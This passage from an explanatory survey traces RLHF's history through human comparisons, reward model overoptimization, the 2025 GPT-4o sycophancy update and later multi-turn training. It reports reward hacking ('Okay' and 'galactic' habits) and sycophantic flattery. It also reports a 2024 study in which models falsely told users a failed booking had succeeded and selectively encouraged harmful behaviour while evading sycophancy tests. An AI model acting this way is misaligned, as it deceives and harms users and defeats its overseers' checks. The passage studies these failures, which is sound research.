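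### Comparing replies instead of scoring them

RLHF also changed what researchers asked people. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people which of two short segments of behaviour was better. They first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, and they describe their model as very similar to a 2012 method by Wilson and colleagues for asking people about trajectories.

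Ziegler's team asked people to pick the best of four texts. In early experiments, they had found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model r then learns from each pair according to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

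If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73 percent of the time. A two-point lead raises this to 88 percent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and labellers don't have to agree on what a 4 out of 5 means.

Having one person compare two replies to the same prompt solves much of the problem that the Alexa Prize teams had with ratings. A user's rating depended on their mood, the topic and the speech recogniser as well as on the bot. In a comparison, these influences apply equally to both replies and mostly cancel out. The label also applies to one reply instead of a 20-turn conversation, and nobody has to write a formula for good conversation, which Li and colleagues had concluded was impossible.

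Comparisons don't remove a bias that the labellers share. The summariser built by Ziegler's team mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred its output to summaries written by people, and the researchers suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. People also disagree about comparisons. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. They had not written the prompts themselves, so they sometimes had to guess what the user wanted.

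In their 2019 chatbot paper, Jaques and colleagues had argued for the opposite approach. They said that feedback that requires pressing a button, as in the method of Christiano's team, does not scale. Their own users seldom voted. OpenAI got round this by hiring people to compare texts. The summariser needed 60,000 human judgements, and InstructGPT's reward model used rankings for 33,000 prompts.

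RLHF took its use of human comparisons from work on robots and games. The two OpenAI teams, Ziegler's and InstructGPT's, also knew of dialogue experiments with human feedback. Ziegler's team mentions Yi and colleagues, who learned a reward from people, and Hancock and colleagues, who asked people what the chatbot should have said instead. PARADISE had fitted a reward to callers' satisfaction 22 years before Ziegler's paper, but neither team includes it in its review of earlier work.

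### Too much of a learned reward

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and a policy can exploit its errors. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained summarisers against a reward model to different degrees and asked people to judge the results. A little training improved the summaries. With more, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

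Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the shape of this curve. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model stood in for people. Its judgements trained a second reward model, the proxy, and the researchers optimised a policy against the proxy while tracking the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed

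R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β depend on such things as the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. (This β has nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty.)

The gain peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where log d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of 20, and by 148 the policy is no better than before training. The second KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times the first for any values of α and β. A KL penalty can help by stopping the policy near the peak, but locating the peak requires an independent measure of quality.

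Since the gold model is also a network, the experiment measures how far two networks' scores diverge. The summary experiment is better evidence about what people prefer. Removing the separate reward model doesn't help with overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the results of methods that train the policy directly on comparisons.

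The problem persists with recent models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter language model on two tasks, replying to a counselling patient and writing short stories. Each task had a reward model based on human preferences and a separate benchmark. The researchers also tried penalties. Every five training steps, another language model checked 32 recent outputs for suspicious habits that the reward model scored highly, and wrote a rule against at most one. A judge then deducted 0.5 points for each rule an output broke.

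| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while benchmark scores fell. By the end, about 60 percent of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" is harmless, so the fault is visible only across many replies. Similarly, the chatbot of Saleh and colleagues asked the same question every time, although a question was a reasonable reply on its own.

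Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons, aimed at the habits they had found, to the original set of about 30,000. The policy then exploited the reward model mostly through new habits, and the benchmark score again rose and then fell. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons (78.5 and 78.6 percent), so this kind of test does not reveal that a policy will exploit the reward model.

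Language models assigned the benchmark scores, and the model that wrote the penalties was also the main judge for counselling, which could favour the penalised policy. However, scores from a different judge also fell without penalties (3.85 to 3.54) and ended higher with them (4.06).

Earlier dialogue researchers wrote penalties for particular habits by hand, whereas Baldo and colleagues used a program to find them during training. They cite none of the chatbot experiments of 2016 to 2019, so they probably reached the idea of penalizing habits independently.

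### Rewarding a thumbs-up

Companies can also collect approval from their users for free, usually as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply. This loses the main advantage of comparisons, because the user judges one reply in isolation, so the user's mood, the topic and personal standards affect the label again.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together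 they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and likely amplified the shift.

OpenAI therefore partly blames the thumbs data. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment with the thumbs data removed. Ryan Lowe, a former team lead on InstructGPT, took a firmer view in a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, calling it risky to include such data at all.

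OpenAI's tests had failed to catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' judgment. The user trials also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they shared a bias with the reward. The same thing happened when researchers tested a dialogue policy on the simulated user that had trained it.

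Williams (not the POMDP researcher), Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced more extreme behaviour in an experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small, safety-trained model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to make a booking, such as a flight, with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to respond badly when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

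In a counselling task, users who wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour rewarded the model for giving it. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved properly with everybody else. An average over all users would hardly show the change, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect it.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in safety training improved scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Having another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but the resulting policy sometimes manipulated in subtler ways. The Cambridge group's agreement filter had a similar weakness, since discarding suspicious calls doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones rank policies correctly.

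The researchers simulated all the users in these experiments, most of them with the same small model they were training, and designed these users to reward bad behaviour. They concede that the feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. The results show what a policy can learn from such feedback, but not how often this happens in products.

The lying booking assistant closely resembles the restaurant systems in Cambridge, where 57 percent of callers with incomplete tasks reported success while the policy was training. In both cases, users approve of a failure they haven't noticed. The remedy from the French repair line, which based its reward on the recorded appointment, would work here too. A booking company can base its reward on the tool's record, but no such record exists for advice about a personal problem.

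But the comparison is limited because the Cambridge policy chose among 11 actions, none of which could invent a booking. Callers' mistakes could lead it to favor the wrong action, but it had no means of deliberately causing those mistakes. A language model can write any sentence, so it can falsely tell a user, "Your flight is booked."

The GPT-4o case resembles the Cambridge work even less. Callers in Cambridge reported whether they had succeeded, a question with a correct answer, while a thumbs-up can mean many things. The case also differs from XiaoIce, which Microsoft built to prolong conversations. OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things it measures in trials, but doesn't mention a reward for longer conversations in its account. A closer precedent is the 2019 chatbots, which became polite and cheerful because users responded warmly. Jaques and colleagues presented that as a success,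 and the InstructGPT team cited their paper, but nothing in OpenAI's account of the 2025 update suggests that anyone there took it as a warning.

### One reply at a time

RLHF dropped most of the machinery of the older systems. It has no dialogue acts or short list of permitted actions, and it needs no belief state because the model takes the conversation itself as input. This made sense for InstructGPT, whose users asked for stories, summaries and ideas, because no designer could have listed the slots for all of those. Only 8.4 percent of the prompts in its reward model's dataset were for chat.

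It also dropped the return over a whole conversation. Ouyang and colleagues describe their training environment as a "bandit", in which the model receives a prompt, writes one reply and gets its reward, and the episode ends. In the first booking example, the system's best action was to confirm a destination it was 80 percent sure of. Confirming earns −1 immediately and the rest of its reward later, while printing the ticket has an expected immediate reward of 6, so a system that counted only the immediate reward would print the ticket.

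Human labellers can partly make up for this. If they can see that a clarifying question would help, they may rank it above a hasty answer. But they have to imagine what the user would say next, and the policy gets no feedback on whether they were right.

Some recent work trains on whole conversations again. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), the model receives a question in pieces over several turns. It earns a reward for answering correctly once it has all the pieces, or for declining to answer if some never arrive. Giving up was a degenerate policy in the old systems, but here it is correct when the question is incomplete. A model trained only on unanswerable questions could earn full reward by always declining, and the researchers call mixing them with answerable questions critical.

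Calculating the return over a whole conversation can't fix a bad reward, though. Baldo and colleagues repeated their counselling experiment with up to four replies to a simulated patient, and averaged the reward model's scores. They had hoped the model might detect repetition once its input included earlier replies. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and some of the same habits came back.

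As in older dialogue systems, penalizing length can reduce success along with the number of turns. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) tested this in models that search for information over several turns. Adding a length penalty cut the average from 5.41 turns to 4.66, but success fell from 29.5 to 22.6 percent. Even under the standard booking reward of 20 points for success minus one per turn, the shorter searches would have scored lower (−0.1 against 0.5). One of the paper's own methods averaged 4.93 turns with 29.6 percent success, so some of the extra turns were unnecessary. These searches had no human partner, and a user might value the saved time differently.

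*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) avoids this by penalising length only after a success, and it caps the deduction at 0.3. If a success earns 1 point and a failure earns 0, every successful conversation earns at least 0.7, so any chance of success is better than giving up. That was not true under the standard booking reward. The paper says its penalty is meant to reduce verbosity and was inspired by a 2025 reward for length, so this looks like another rediscovery.

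The design averages the deduction over turns, so a model that writes one overlong turn could halve its penalty by adding a short one. Limiting the total length of a conversation creates a different loophole. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that the policy used up the allowed length on the easy early turns and left later ones cut off or unanswered, until the researchers limited each turn separately.
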